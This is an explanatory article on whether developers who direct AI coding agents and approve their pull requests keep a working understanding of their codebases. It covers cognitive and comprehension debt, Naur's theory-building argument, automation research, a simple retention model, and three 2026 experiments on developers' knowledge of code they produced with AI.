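# Human familiarity with codebases written mostly by AI agents

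## What it means to know a codebase, and what AI agents changed

A codebase is all of a software system's source code, along with its tests and configuration. Familiarity with a codebase is a person's working understanding of what the system does, why it is built the way it is, and what a change to it would affect. Developers used to gain this understanding largely by writing the code. AI coding agents now write a growing share of the code, and the people responsible for the software spend more of their time directing agents and checking the results. Since 2024, engineers and researchers have worried that these people may stop understanding their own systems, a problem best known as "cognitive debt".

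An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model. It takes a task in ordinary language, reads the codebase, writes or modifies files, and runs them, working over many steps with little human input. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of how people program with AI, dates the move to such agents to 2024–2025. Before that, most tools completed code as the programmer typed. Conversational editors appeared from 2023, but developers using them still reviewed and tested the output. In the review's most extreme account, a developer named Steinberger describes running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read the code.

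On many teams, a developer must approve an agent's changes before they merge into the codebase. The agent submits its proposed changes as a pull request, and the developer does a code review. She reads the diff, which shows the changed lines beside the old ones, and then approves the changes, rejects them or asks for corrections.

Suppose a developer maintains a small company's billing system, and an agent opens a pull request that cuts the wait before retrying a failed card payment from ten minutes to one. She wrote the payments module herself, and she remembers that one bank's server once treated two quick attempts as two purchases and that the nightly accounts job assumes a ten-minute gap. She rejects the change in a minute or two. The next day an agent proposes the same kind of change to the refunds module, which agents wrote over the spring in a series of pull requests that she approved.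 The code is tidy and the tests pass, but she does not know whether anything depends on the wait or whether an agent just picked a round number. She can read the module, trace which other parts call it and search old pull requests for a reason, or she can approve the change because the tests pass.

### What familiarity consists of

In the payments module, the developer knew without looking anything up where the code for the wait was, why the number was ten and what would break if it were one. Developers hold such knowledge as a mental model, a picture of the program's structure and behaviour that they reason with. Building one takes time and effort, as Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). An engineer with a good model reads a diff with knowledge that a stranger lacks, and very little of it appears in the changed lines. In *Comprehension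 Debt*, Osmani (2026) writes that such an engineer has a sense of which behaviours other things depend on, remembers why the team made an odd decision under pressure eight months ago, and notices when a harmless-looking tidy-up alters something users rely on.

Nobody understands all of a large system. The engineer Charity Majors remarked in a 2024 essay for the Stack Overflow blog, *Generative AI is not going to build your engineering team for you*, that people who claim to understand the system they run either have a very small one or know too little to see the gaps. Teams manage because different members know different parts. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore treat one person's ignorance as harmless so long as someone else on the team can fill the gap when needed. For the refunds module, a colleague who had followed the work closely would be enough. There may be no such colleague if agents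 wrote the module and every human who approved it read it as lightly as she did.

Familiarity with a codebase is also different from skill at programming. Majors estimated that a newly hired senior engineer needs roughly six to nine months to build a mental model of a company's system and get up to speed with its tools, and about a year to reach full pace. Her figures are a practitioner's rule of thumb, but they give an idea of how much a skilled programmer still has to learn about a new system.

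### Cognitive debt and the terms around it

Tavantzis and colleagues, who reviewed 76 practitioner sources on cognitive debt, define it as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has of its software and the understanding that present or future work on it requires. Under this definition, incomplete understanding is a problem only when the work requires more. Developers have always used libraries and copied snippets that they did not fully understand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the example of code that fetches some data from a database and outputs it in a standard format. Anyone can make a solid guess at how it works, and the details matter little.

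"Comprehension debt" often means the same thing, though Osmani defines it more broadly, as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. By that definition, every unread line adds to the debt, including Willison's database code. If a study finds that developers cannot explain code an agent wrote for them, that is comprehension debt in Osmani's sense. Whether it is also debt in the narrower sense depends on what the developers will have to do with the code later, which they may not know until something fails.

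According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham coined the debt metaphor in 1992 for the trade a team makes when it ships immature code quickly and risks a near standstill later. This technical debt is a property of the code. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, adds two other kinds: cognitive debt, which is in people, and intent debt, which is in the documents, tests and decision records that should record what a system is for but don't. If the refunds module repeated one calculation in four places, that would be technical debt. If no one on the team could say what depends on the wait, the team would have cognitive debt. If no comment, test or old discussion recorded why the wait exists, it would also have intent debt.

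The debts make one another worse. Newcomers cannot form an accurate mental model of a system whose purpose nobody wrote down, people who misunderstand a system make poor changes to it, and poor code is harder to understand. Storey nevertheless thinks AI may reduce technical debt while the other two grow, because agents can restructure messy code and write missing tests. A codebase could then look better by every measure that engineers apply to code and still be unsafe for its team to change.

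Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and they blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The example illustrates the concept well, but it is weak evidence about AI because Storey does not report how much of the code AI had written, and a hurried team of beginners could lose track of its own design without using AI.

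"Cognitive debt" also has another meaning. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays uses the term for a decline in a person's own mental engagement. That meaning is closer to developers' fear of losing their skills, which users of an IBM code assistant expressed in the summer of 2024 (*Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, 2024). Developers can lose either their coding skills or their understanding of a codebase without losing the other. For example, an excellent programmer may not understand a module that agents wrote last month. Tavantzis and colleagues list the loss of skill among the consequences that practitioners attribute to cognitive debt, separately from the debt itself.

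### How the concern arose

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, February 2024) is an early statement of the concern, from before agents were widely used. It drew on decades of research into pilots, air traffic controllers and others who supervise automation. People who watch a machine do a task instead of doing it themselves tend to lose situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The paper described the same shift "from production to evaluation" in studies of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. One participant in an earlier study did not spot an error straight away, and felt that they would have understood the code better had they written it. These suggestions were short, and the programmer still assembled the program around them.

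Others soon applied this idea to whole systems. In June 2024 Majors argued that writing code had always been the easy part of software, and that generative AI had done nothing to help with the hard part, which is understanding, operating and extending that code. Adam Tornhill, who founded a company that makes code analysis tools, came closest to the present concern in his October essay *Coding on AI* (Tornhill, 2024). He called familiarity a fundamental property of maintainable code, and cited a classroom experiment in which students who used ChatGPT finished their tasks fastest but then did much worse when they had to solve the problem from memory. He asked what would happen if many developers finished tasks quickly without understanding the code, and the AI one day failed and left the organisation with a massive codebase that no one understood. In the same month, *Complacency with AI-generated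 code* (Thoughtworks, 2024), an entry in the consultancy's regular guide to software practice, warned that a few good experiences with an assistant tempt developers to review its suggestions less carefully.

These warnings were still based on the assumption that somebody was reading the code. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described working without reading it, which he called "vibe coding". In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 6 February, he wrote that he accepted every change, no longer read the diffs and pasted error messages back in without comment. He added that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension and that he would "have to really read through it for a while". Fortune reported in *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) that the term had spread throughout Silicon Valley within weeks. Karpathy presented this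 way of working as a liberation, but his account can also be read as a description of a programmer who no longer knows his own project.

The term "comprehension debt" was in use by the autumn. Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credited it to Jason Gorman of the firm Codemanship, and reported that engineers at his customers' companies struggled to understand code that was technically their own. Sanglé-Ferrière sells an AI tool for code review, so he had a commercial interest in the diagnosis. A few days later the blogger jduncan, who builds software with several agents, quoted Gorman's explanation that the debt arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. While looking for a fault, the blogger had once found a whole piece of middleware, software that connects other components, that its owner didn't know was in the system. The term "cognitive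 debt" was also being applied to programming by then. On 8 October 2025, Willison quoted the developer Simon Højberg on the "cognitive debt of LLM-laden coding".

Storey's post of 9 February 2026 made the second term, "cognitive debt", common. She drew on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that a program is a theory in its developers' minds as well as a text, and argued that a team can lose that theory even when the agents' code would be easy to understand. Willison recognised the problem in his own work. He had been generating entire features from prompts without reviewing how they worked, and described "getting lost in my own projects". Thoughtworks' *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026) added the term to the consultancy's guide in April, with the advice "Caution".

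Several readers objected that Storey had given a new name to bad engineering. Michael Würsch and others argued that clear specifications, rigorous review and good documentation should prevent the loss of understanding. In a second post, on 18 February, Storey agreed in principle but replied that incentives had changed, because AI makes it so easy to add structure to a system that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down for their understanding to keep pace. In her paper the following month, she conceded that cognitive debt is old but argued that it can now build up faster and is harder to notice. This seems a reasonable answer, but it makes the dispute one about quantities, and the posts and essays of these two years contain hardly any figures. In November 2026, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* still described empirical studies of missing comprehension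 in specific pieces of software as rare.

### Insider or outsider

Context time is the time a person must spend learning about a system before they can judge or make a change to it. In-house overseers, the developers who work on a system and check what agents do to it, used to do most of this learning while writing code, and hardly noticed it. Majors told LeadDev, a software engineering publication, that developers never know more about their code than while they are writing it. An outside reviewer is a competent person with no prior knowledge of the system, who must learn about it before each judgement. This raises the question of whether in-house overseers who no longer write code are now in the same position as outside reviewers.

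Developers who oversee agents may still be insiders, since they choose the tasks, settle the design, hear from users and read at least some of the diffs. Practitioners surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected to spend more time reading code than writing it, and the paper notes that this shift need not reduce comprehension. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that agents will have the knowledge of the software and humans the knowledge of the organisation. Under that division, an overseer would know why the company gives refunds but would have to look up how the refunds module works.

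People who oversee AI agents may instead be outsiders to their own codebase. Every developer who inherits a departed colleague's code starts that way, but gets to know it over some months by reading, repairing and rewriting it. An overseer whose agents also do the repairing and rewriting may remain as unfamiliar with the code as on the first day.

Overseers may also skip the work of understanding the code, which makes their familiarity with it harder to measure. Developers tend to avoid that work when finishing the task has priority, according to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), and they can now ask an AI to critique or test the code instead. An overseer who does this will look quick, perhaps as quick as someone who knows the module well, so speed of approval doesn't show whether she is an insider. A better test is to compare how long she takes to reach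 a sound judgement on agent-written code she approved with how long a competent stranger takes to reach an equally sound one. If the times are about equal, approving the code taught her little that helps her judge it. The result may differ between modules, as it did for the developer with the billing system.

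## Why approving code may teach less than writing it

The theoretical case that developers learn little from code they only approve is older than AI agents. Its best-known source is a 1984 lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program handles some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

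### Naur's argument

Naur called this understanding a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to fit a new demand into the existing design. The developer with the billing system has the theory of her payments module. She knows the reasons for the ten-minute wait, and if the bank replaced its server, she could work out whether the wait was still needed.

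Documents can record some of this, but Naur denied that they could record all of it. To change a program well, a programmer has to notice how the new requirement resembles something the program already does. People notice such resemblances without following rules, just as they recognise a face or a tune without being able to list the criteria. A manual can describe every feature of a program, but the reader still has to see which one suits the case at hand.

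Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend the programming language slightly and move to a different computer, so it started from A's compiler. It had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and access to A's members for advice. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the design and made no use of facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

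Group A did a code reviewer's job quickly and well because its members had built the compiler. An in-house overseer who approves changes to a module that agents wrote has the same job, but like group B, she learned about the code by reading it. Her one advantage over group B is that she probably asked for the module, so she knows what it is for, even if she cannot explain why the code is the way it is.

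Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher. Naur thought it impossible to rebuild a theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. If agents wrote the refunds module and nobody followed the work closely, a newcomer has no one to learn from.

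The evidence for this is thin. Naur described two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people who were there. The second was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, while those who ran individual installations regularly got stuck despite having documentation and guidance. Naur does not say that the fault-finders wrote the system, but they had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. This suggests that people can acquire a program's theory by working on it for a long time, which is a more hopeful precedent for overseers than the compiler case.

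Two 2026 papers dispute Naur's strongest claim, that text cannot carry a program's theory. *Knowledge as Code* argues that because coding agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be stored outside them, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* notes that if Naur is right, an agent cannot learn the theory and the programmer alone must carry it, but also argues that well-written prose can convey a theory very effectively. Agents' lack of memory implies where their theory would have to be stored, but doesn't show that the code contains it. Still, whenever an agent starts from the text alone and makes a sound change to a large system, that is some evidence that text carries more than Naur allowed. Even if the text were perfect, the overseer would have to read it to learn the theory, and how much she learned would depend on how much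 people retain from reading.

### Remembering what one has produced

Psychologists have found that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) gave this finding its name and tested it with pairs of words. In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards. Some read complete pairs aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid", the letter "f" and the rule "synonym", and had to come up with "fast" themselves. Everyone said the same words aloud, but the students who had produced the second word later recognised more of these words and were more confident in their answers. The advantage appeared in all five experiments. It did not depend on whether students expected a test, which matters here because developers do not write code to memorise it.

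In the third experiment, the advantage covered only the words that students had produced. They recognised the cue words beside them no better than students who had read both. By analogy, typing a function would not by itself teach a developer much about the code around it. She would learn that from the other work that writing involves. *Agents That Teach* (2026) says that before developers had AI assistants, they searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternative solutions and wrote a fix that they could understand and justify. Storey similarly argues that writing even a messy program leaves its author with a partial mental model, which a developer who accepts the same program from an AI may never form.

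The generation effect has limits that matter for code. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of 86 studies that found a modest average effect size of 0.40. It also reviews experiments in which the effect reversed. Novices learned geometric formulae better by generating them, but learned to solve problems with the formulae better by studying worked examples. More expert learners benefited from generating in both cases. Chen and colleagues argue that solving a complicated problem requires holding many related things in mind at once, which leaves novices too little capacity to learn from it.

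Understanding a program means holding many related things in mind, so a newcomer may well learn more from studying well-explained code than from struggling to write it. But people study worked examples in order to learn, and a developer who scans a diff for mistakes may learn much less. Developers who already know a system resemble the expert learners, so they should lose the most by giving up writing code. These conclusions extrapolate from studies of word lists and school geometry to systems that people work on for years.

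### Supervising a process that a machine runs

Work on industrial automation gives a different reason to expect a loss. It concerns people who knew a system well before a machine took it over. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that both tasks require close knowledge of the process, and that automation removes the daily practice that maintains this knowledge. Most of her examples came from process plants, and some from aircraft cockpits.

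Operators can devise a response to an unfamiliar fault only if they know the process well. But people recall knowledge less easily the less they use it, and Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and get feedback on whether it worked. A developer who writes code gets such feedback whenever a test fails unexpectedly. When an agent runs the tests and corrects its own errors, the agent gets most of that feedback and the developer sees the final version.

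Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand kept predictions and recent decisions in their heads, and they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time and must act on very little information. Those 15 to 30 minutes are a kind of early measurement of context time, and Bainbridge's operators needed them even on a plant they knew.

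Checking the machine is also hard when it was installed because it makes better decisions than people. The operator cannot verify each decision and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She also reported a concern that automated plants were working because their supervisors had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Many developers who oversee agents today likewise learned their systems by writing them. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

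*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and warns that people who rely on them become less able to oversee them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is more cautious, noting that her evidence is industrial and predates AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy. The analogy overstates the problem in one way and understates it in another. A plant operator may have only seconds to respond to a fault, while a reviewer can take as long as they want to read a pull request, so a poor grasp of the system's current state does less harm in review than it would during an outage. But an operator who spends a year away from the controls returns to much the same plant, whereas agents may have rebuilt half of a developer's system in that time.

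An overseer may not notice that she has lost familiarity with the code. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong. If code reviewers react the same way, an overseer's feeling that she knows a module is poor evidence that she does.

### A model of knowledge gained and lost

A simple model shows how these effects could combine. All its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the argument and does not estimate anything. Let K be the share of a codebase that a developer knows. Each quarter, new code replaces a share c of the codebase, and she forgets a share f of what she knew about the rest. She writes a share w of the new code by hand and reviews what agents write. She retains a share a of the code she writes and a share b of the code she reviews. Next quarter she will know:

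K(next) = (1 − c)(1 − f)K + c[wa + (1 − w)b]

The first part is the old code she still knows, and the second is the new code she has learned. Wherever K starts, it approaches a level at which she gains as much each quarter as she loses:

K(settled) = c[wa + (1 − w)b] / [1 − (1 − c)(1 − f)]

Suppose a fifth of the code is new each quarter (c = 0.2), she forgets a tenth of what she knew (f = 0.1), and she retains 90% of what she writes (a = 0.9) but 30% of what she reviews (b = 0.3). If she writes all the new code, K settles at 0.18/0.28, or about 64%. If she writes a tenth of it and reviews the rest, K settles at 0.072/0.28, or about 26%.

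| Scenario | c | w | b | K settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new code handwritten | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 64% |
| A tenth handwritten | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| A tenth handwritten, review teaches twice as much | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Output doubles, review teaches as much as before | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Output doubles, review hours stay fixed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 20% |

A developer who used to write all the code and switches to writing a tenth of it still knows about 53% of the code after one quarter and 36% after a year. For much of that year she reviews agents' work using knowledge she gained by writing code, so a trial in the first months after a team adopts agents would make review look safer than it will later be. A colleague who joins after the switch starts out knowing none of the code and never knows more than 26% of it.

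The gap between a and b accounts for most of the result. If reviewing taught as much as writing, K would settle at 64% however little she wrote. Faster output by itself raises K from 26% to 31%, because more of the code is recent and she has had less time to forget it. K falls to 20% only if we also assume that she retains half as much of each part when she spreads the same review hours over twice as much code. Even 20% is generous, because it assumes she writes twice as many lines by hand as before. If she writes the same number, w falls to 0.05 and K to about 16%.

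In the model, a little hands-on work, similar to Bainbridge's remedy, raises K less than better review does. Writing a fifth of the new code instead of a tenth raises K from 26% to 30%, while doubling what the developer retains from review raises it to 45%. But the model counts every line equally, and a sensible developer would choose to write the parts that matter most.

Forgetting also lowers K, which would otherwise settle at 90% for the developer who writes everything and 36% for the one who writes a tenth. Researchers have measured how developers forget source code, but the rate used here is a guess, and it is the same for code a developer wrote and code she skimmed. The model also leaves out learning old code, which a developer might do while fixing a fault or answering a user's question. If the second developer learned a tenth of the surviving code she did not know each quarter, her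 K would settle near 42% instead of 26%.

### Understanding was always partial

One objection is that developers have always managed with a partial understanding of libraries, copied snippets and inherited systems. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the software engineer Haldar argues that they have to, because a theory of a system must fit in a human brain. A developer must therefore be able to say what a part does and then stop thinking about how it works. He thinks she needs to understand the right layer of the system in enough detail for the decision she is making.

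This objection rules out reading K as a score out of 100. A developer who knows 26% of the code may be well equipped if her decisions depend on that part, while one who knows 64% may not know the part that fails. Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt takes this into account. Even on this view, somebody must understand the relevant layer when a decision comes up, and the objection gives no reason to think that approving pull requests provides that understanding.

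A developer can ignore the inside of a popular library because other people maintain it, document it and fix its faults. She can leave a module to a colleague because she can ask him about it. The refunds module may have neither outside maintainers nor a colleague who knows it, so these precedents may not apply. Inherited systems are the closest precedent, but a discouraging one. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly repeats a description of AI-generated code as legacy code "from the day it's written". Its author had the same trouble with code he wrote by hand, when he added two features without thinking about the overall structure and then found no simple way to add a third.

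Code generators are a more favourable precedent. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) notes that developers who used GeneXus, which generated programs in languages such as Cobol and Java, did not read the output. They maintained a model of what the system should do and treated the generated code as disposable, so they knew the thing they changed. A team that works this way with agents might not need to know the code at all. Haldar thinks this is already possible for some kinds of application, but says that in most cases developers cannot yet discard agents' code and regenerate it from the specification with confidence. The billing team keeps its code, and each agent builds on what earlier agents left. Nobody could tell from a specification that contained only "retry failed refunds" whether the wait could be shorter.

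Relying on the rest of the team also takes more reviewing. When people wrote the code, at least one person had worked out each change, and a reviewer became the second person to know it. When an agent writes a change, the person who approves it may be the only one who has read it. Suppose five developers each review a different fifth of the codebase and know 26% of that fifth. Together they know 26% of the code. If all five review everything and each independently retains a random 26%, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them knows any given part. That figure is optimistic, since colleagues tend to remember the same prominent parts, and it requires five people to read every change.

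## Experiments on code that participants had just produced with AI

If developers learn less from approving code than from writing it, they should know less about code they got from an AI than about code they wrote, even minutes later. Researchers had rarely tested this before 2026. Experiments on program comprehension usually use code that participants didn't write. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, who ran the experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that none of the 95 such studies in a survey measured how well participants understood their own code. Experiments with AI assistants, including *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) and one by Shen and Tamkin, had mostly tested what people learned about an existing codebase or library. Three experiments published between July and November 2026 instead tested people on programs they had just produced with AI.

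### A search for planted errors

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders, because each of the 35 participants acted as both. They were students, academics and professional developers with at least basic Java skills. Each participant read the descriptions of three small programming tasks, solved one by hand and another with an AI chat, and did not attempt the third. A randomised procedure assigned the tasks to these conditions.

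The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each solution was a single method. The chat ran on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Its first answer to the grades task was wrong in all ten of the researchers' own trials, so participants assigned the AI for that task probably had to correct it. Each solution had to pass a set of tests before the participant moved on, so all the programs worked when the second half of the session began.

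The researchers told participants beforehand that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expect questions about their code study it harder. After a participant finished programming, the experimenter planted four errors in each of their programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical errors were a number off by one, a negated condition, and a minus sign in place of a plus. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, with the task description on the screen.

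| | Wrote the code by hand | Produced it with the AI chat | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time until they finished searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per error found, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked lines that were correct code | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

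The modelled times come from a statistical analysis that adjusts for each participant's skill and experience, the task and the order of tasks. It uses the logarithms of the times, so a few very slow searches affect it less than they would a simple average. In this analysis, people took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in code they had written. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison by mistake.) The difference between handwritten and AI-assisted code is much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

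For each error they found, participants said whether they had remembered the original code or had worked out that something was wrong. They credited memory for 59.3% of the errors they found in handwritten code and 34.3% of those they found in AI-assisted code. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates suggests that participants caught roughly 52% of all planted errors from memory and 36% by reasoning in handwritten code, compared with 27% and 53% in AI-assisted code. By this estimate, reasoning made up for most of the drop in recall.

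Five participants thought their own mistakes had helped them, because they then knew what could go wrong. This fits Bainbridge's argument about feedback. Someone who gets a correct method from the chat doesn't make those mistakes.

Participants solved a task about ten minutes faster with the AI chat, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average instead of 24 minutes 41 seconds. With the chat, they also spent half a minute longer searching for errors and missed about a third of an error more on average. They did not use the saved time to check the code more thoroughly. Screen recordings show no clear difference between the two conditions in how participants ran and tested their programs, and ten participants admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said the rest was "a problem for my future self" since the tests passed.

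How participants used the chat also seems to matter. Oertel and colleagues measured what share of the lines in each final program came from the AI's replies, and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. Participants who scored high on either measure took longer per error, and those who scored high on both were slower still, beyond the two separate effects. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants also chose how to use the chat, so weaker programmers, who would have searched more slowly anyway, may have copied more.

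Before they knew about the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood each program they had produced. Eighteen gave both programs the same rating, twelve rated the handwritten one higher and three the AI-assisted one. A rating one point higher on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error, so the ratings had some predictive value. That is more encouraging than the research on overconfidence that Storey cites, although more than half of the participants noticed no difference between their two programs. In the interviews, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said that it usually feels more like unknown code.

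### How far AI-assisted authors moved towards being outsiders

Because the same people searched all three kinds of code, we can work out where AI-assisted authors stand between insiders and outsiders. Let 0 stand for their performance on code they wrote by hand and 1 for their performance on code they had never seen:

position = (AI-assisted − handwritten) / (unseen − handwritten)

Measured by the modelled times, AI-assisted authors had moved about a sixth of the way from insider to outsider: (41.6 − 32.5) / (87.2 − 32.5) = 0.17. Measured by the share of errors found, they had moved about two fifths of the way: (80 − 88.5) / (66.9 − 88.5) = 0.39. The simple averages of the times give about a third. Errors found from memory give about a half, if outsiders are scored as zero because they have never seen the code.

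The time measure gives a lower figure partly because people who have never seen the code have to work out the whole method before they can judge any line of it. People who had produced a method with the chat had already tested and submitted it, so they could skip most of that work even if they remembered little of the detail. Participants also decided for themselves when to stop searching. Someone who misses an error and finishes early loses little when the measure is seconds per error found, but the missed error counts fully against them on the other measure. The modelling lowers the figure further because it reduces the weight of the slowest searches.

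For a code reviewer, a missed error usually does more harm than a slow search, so the two-fifths figure is the more relevant of the two. It is also less certain. Across all 35 participants, handwritten and AI-assisted code differed by 12 errors out of 140, and Oertel and colleagues did not test that difference separately for statistical significance. The one-sixth figure is uncertain too. If we hold the times for handwritten and unseen code fixed, the confidence interval runs from almost none of the distance between them to more than a third of it.

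Neither figure can be extrapolated to a large system. An outsider could read an entire program in this experiment within four minutes, which kept her disadvantage small. AI-assisted authors could reread it just as easily, and did so to make up for what they had not remembered. In a codebase of several hundred thousand lines, such reading is the context time that an insider is supposed to save. An overseer who cannot reread everything a change might affect depends more on memory, and on measures of memory the AI-assisted authors had already lost half of their advantage.

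The experiment may also exaggerate the loss. Participants read the description of the third task believing they might have to solve it, so even as outsiders they knew exactly what the code was for. An outside reviewer of a company's billing system would start with much less information and do worse, so the AI-assisted author would seem more familiar with the code by comparison.

The planted errors were also ones that a careful reader could spot from the method alone. The reasons for the ten-minute wait in the payments module lay outside the code, so reading the changed line carefully would not reveal them. An author who wrote every line and remembers it well could still fail a test about those reasons if she never learned them.

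Another difference is that participants used a chat, which leaves the user to copy code into the program. People who use an agent may not look at the code at all. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions, one with a chat assistant and one with an agent. In one session the students worked on a project of their own and in the other on an unfamiliar codebase. On their own projects, students read code in 73% of the intervals between prompts with the chat and 29% with the agent. With the agent, they mostly checked whether the running application did what they wanted.

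On the unfamiliar codebase, students with the agent read code in 34% of the intervals, slightly more often than other students did on their own projects. Having built a project themselves did not seem to make students read the agent's changes to it. Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension, and 11 students are too few for firm conclusions, but their results suggest that experiments with a chat assistant understate what people lose when they work with an agent.

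### An agent compared with a restricted chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game within 50 minutes. The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, on which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files and briefly summarized each change, which they could accept or reject. The other students had a chatbot that could not see their code and answered syntax questions with a few lines of general example code, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

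The control group therefore had AI too. Balepur and colleagues chose this over a ban because participants often ignore bans and use ChatGPT anyway. The experiment compares people who direct an AI with people who write code with some help from one, so it does not measure how well students would have known a program they had written without AI.

After finishing, the students answered 12 questions about their own code. A language model tailored the questions to each program, and the students could see only the snippets in the questions. The scores below are the share of correct answers.

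| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is from your program? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Which of these names occur in your program? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| What is this part of your program for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where guessing would give 0.5. Assuming that students either knew the answer or guessed, those with the agent recognised about a fifth of the snippets and those with the chatbot about nine tenths. But the two snippets in each question did the same thing in different words, so this tested memory for wording, and a developer can forget a function's wording and still know what it does and why it is there.

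The questions about purpose are closer to what an overseer needs to know, and students with the agent did clearly worse on these too. But anyone who knew the programming language could answer some of them. In one, students were shown a styling rule and asked how it selects the parts of a page it applies to. The two groups had scored about the same on a quiz of web skills beforehand, so students with the chatbot may have refreshed their general knowledge while writing code. The gap between 0.63 and 0.86 probably reflects some of that general knowledge as well as familiarity with the program.

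The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, the task most like code review. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. Scores of about 0.75 left room for improvement, so easiness doesn't fully explain the result. A more important reason is probably that each question showed the relevant code. For example, students could work out from the snippet what would happen if someone renamed a page element while the code that looked for it kept the old name. The result is encouraging for changes whose consequences are visible in the diff, but an outside reviewer can judge those changes too.

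The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Only 16% had expected such a task. This time everyone had the restricted chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, scoring 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A further analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. Students with the agent began with a more complete game, which went with a gain of about 0.18, but they understood their code less well, which went with a loss of about 0.20. The researchers did not assign understanding at random, so students who understood their code may have been better at adding features for other reasons. If these estimates are roughly right, the even result depended on how many students with the chatbot had to extend an unfinished game. A company's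 software usually works before anyone changes it, whoever wrote it, so its developers would have no such head start to offset the loss from weaker understanding.

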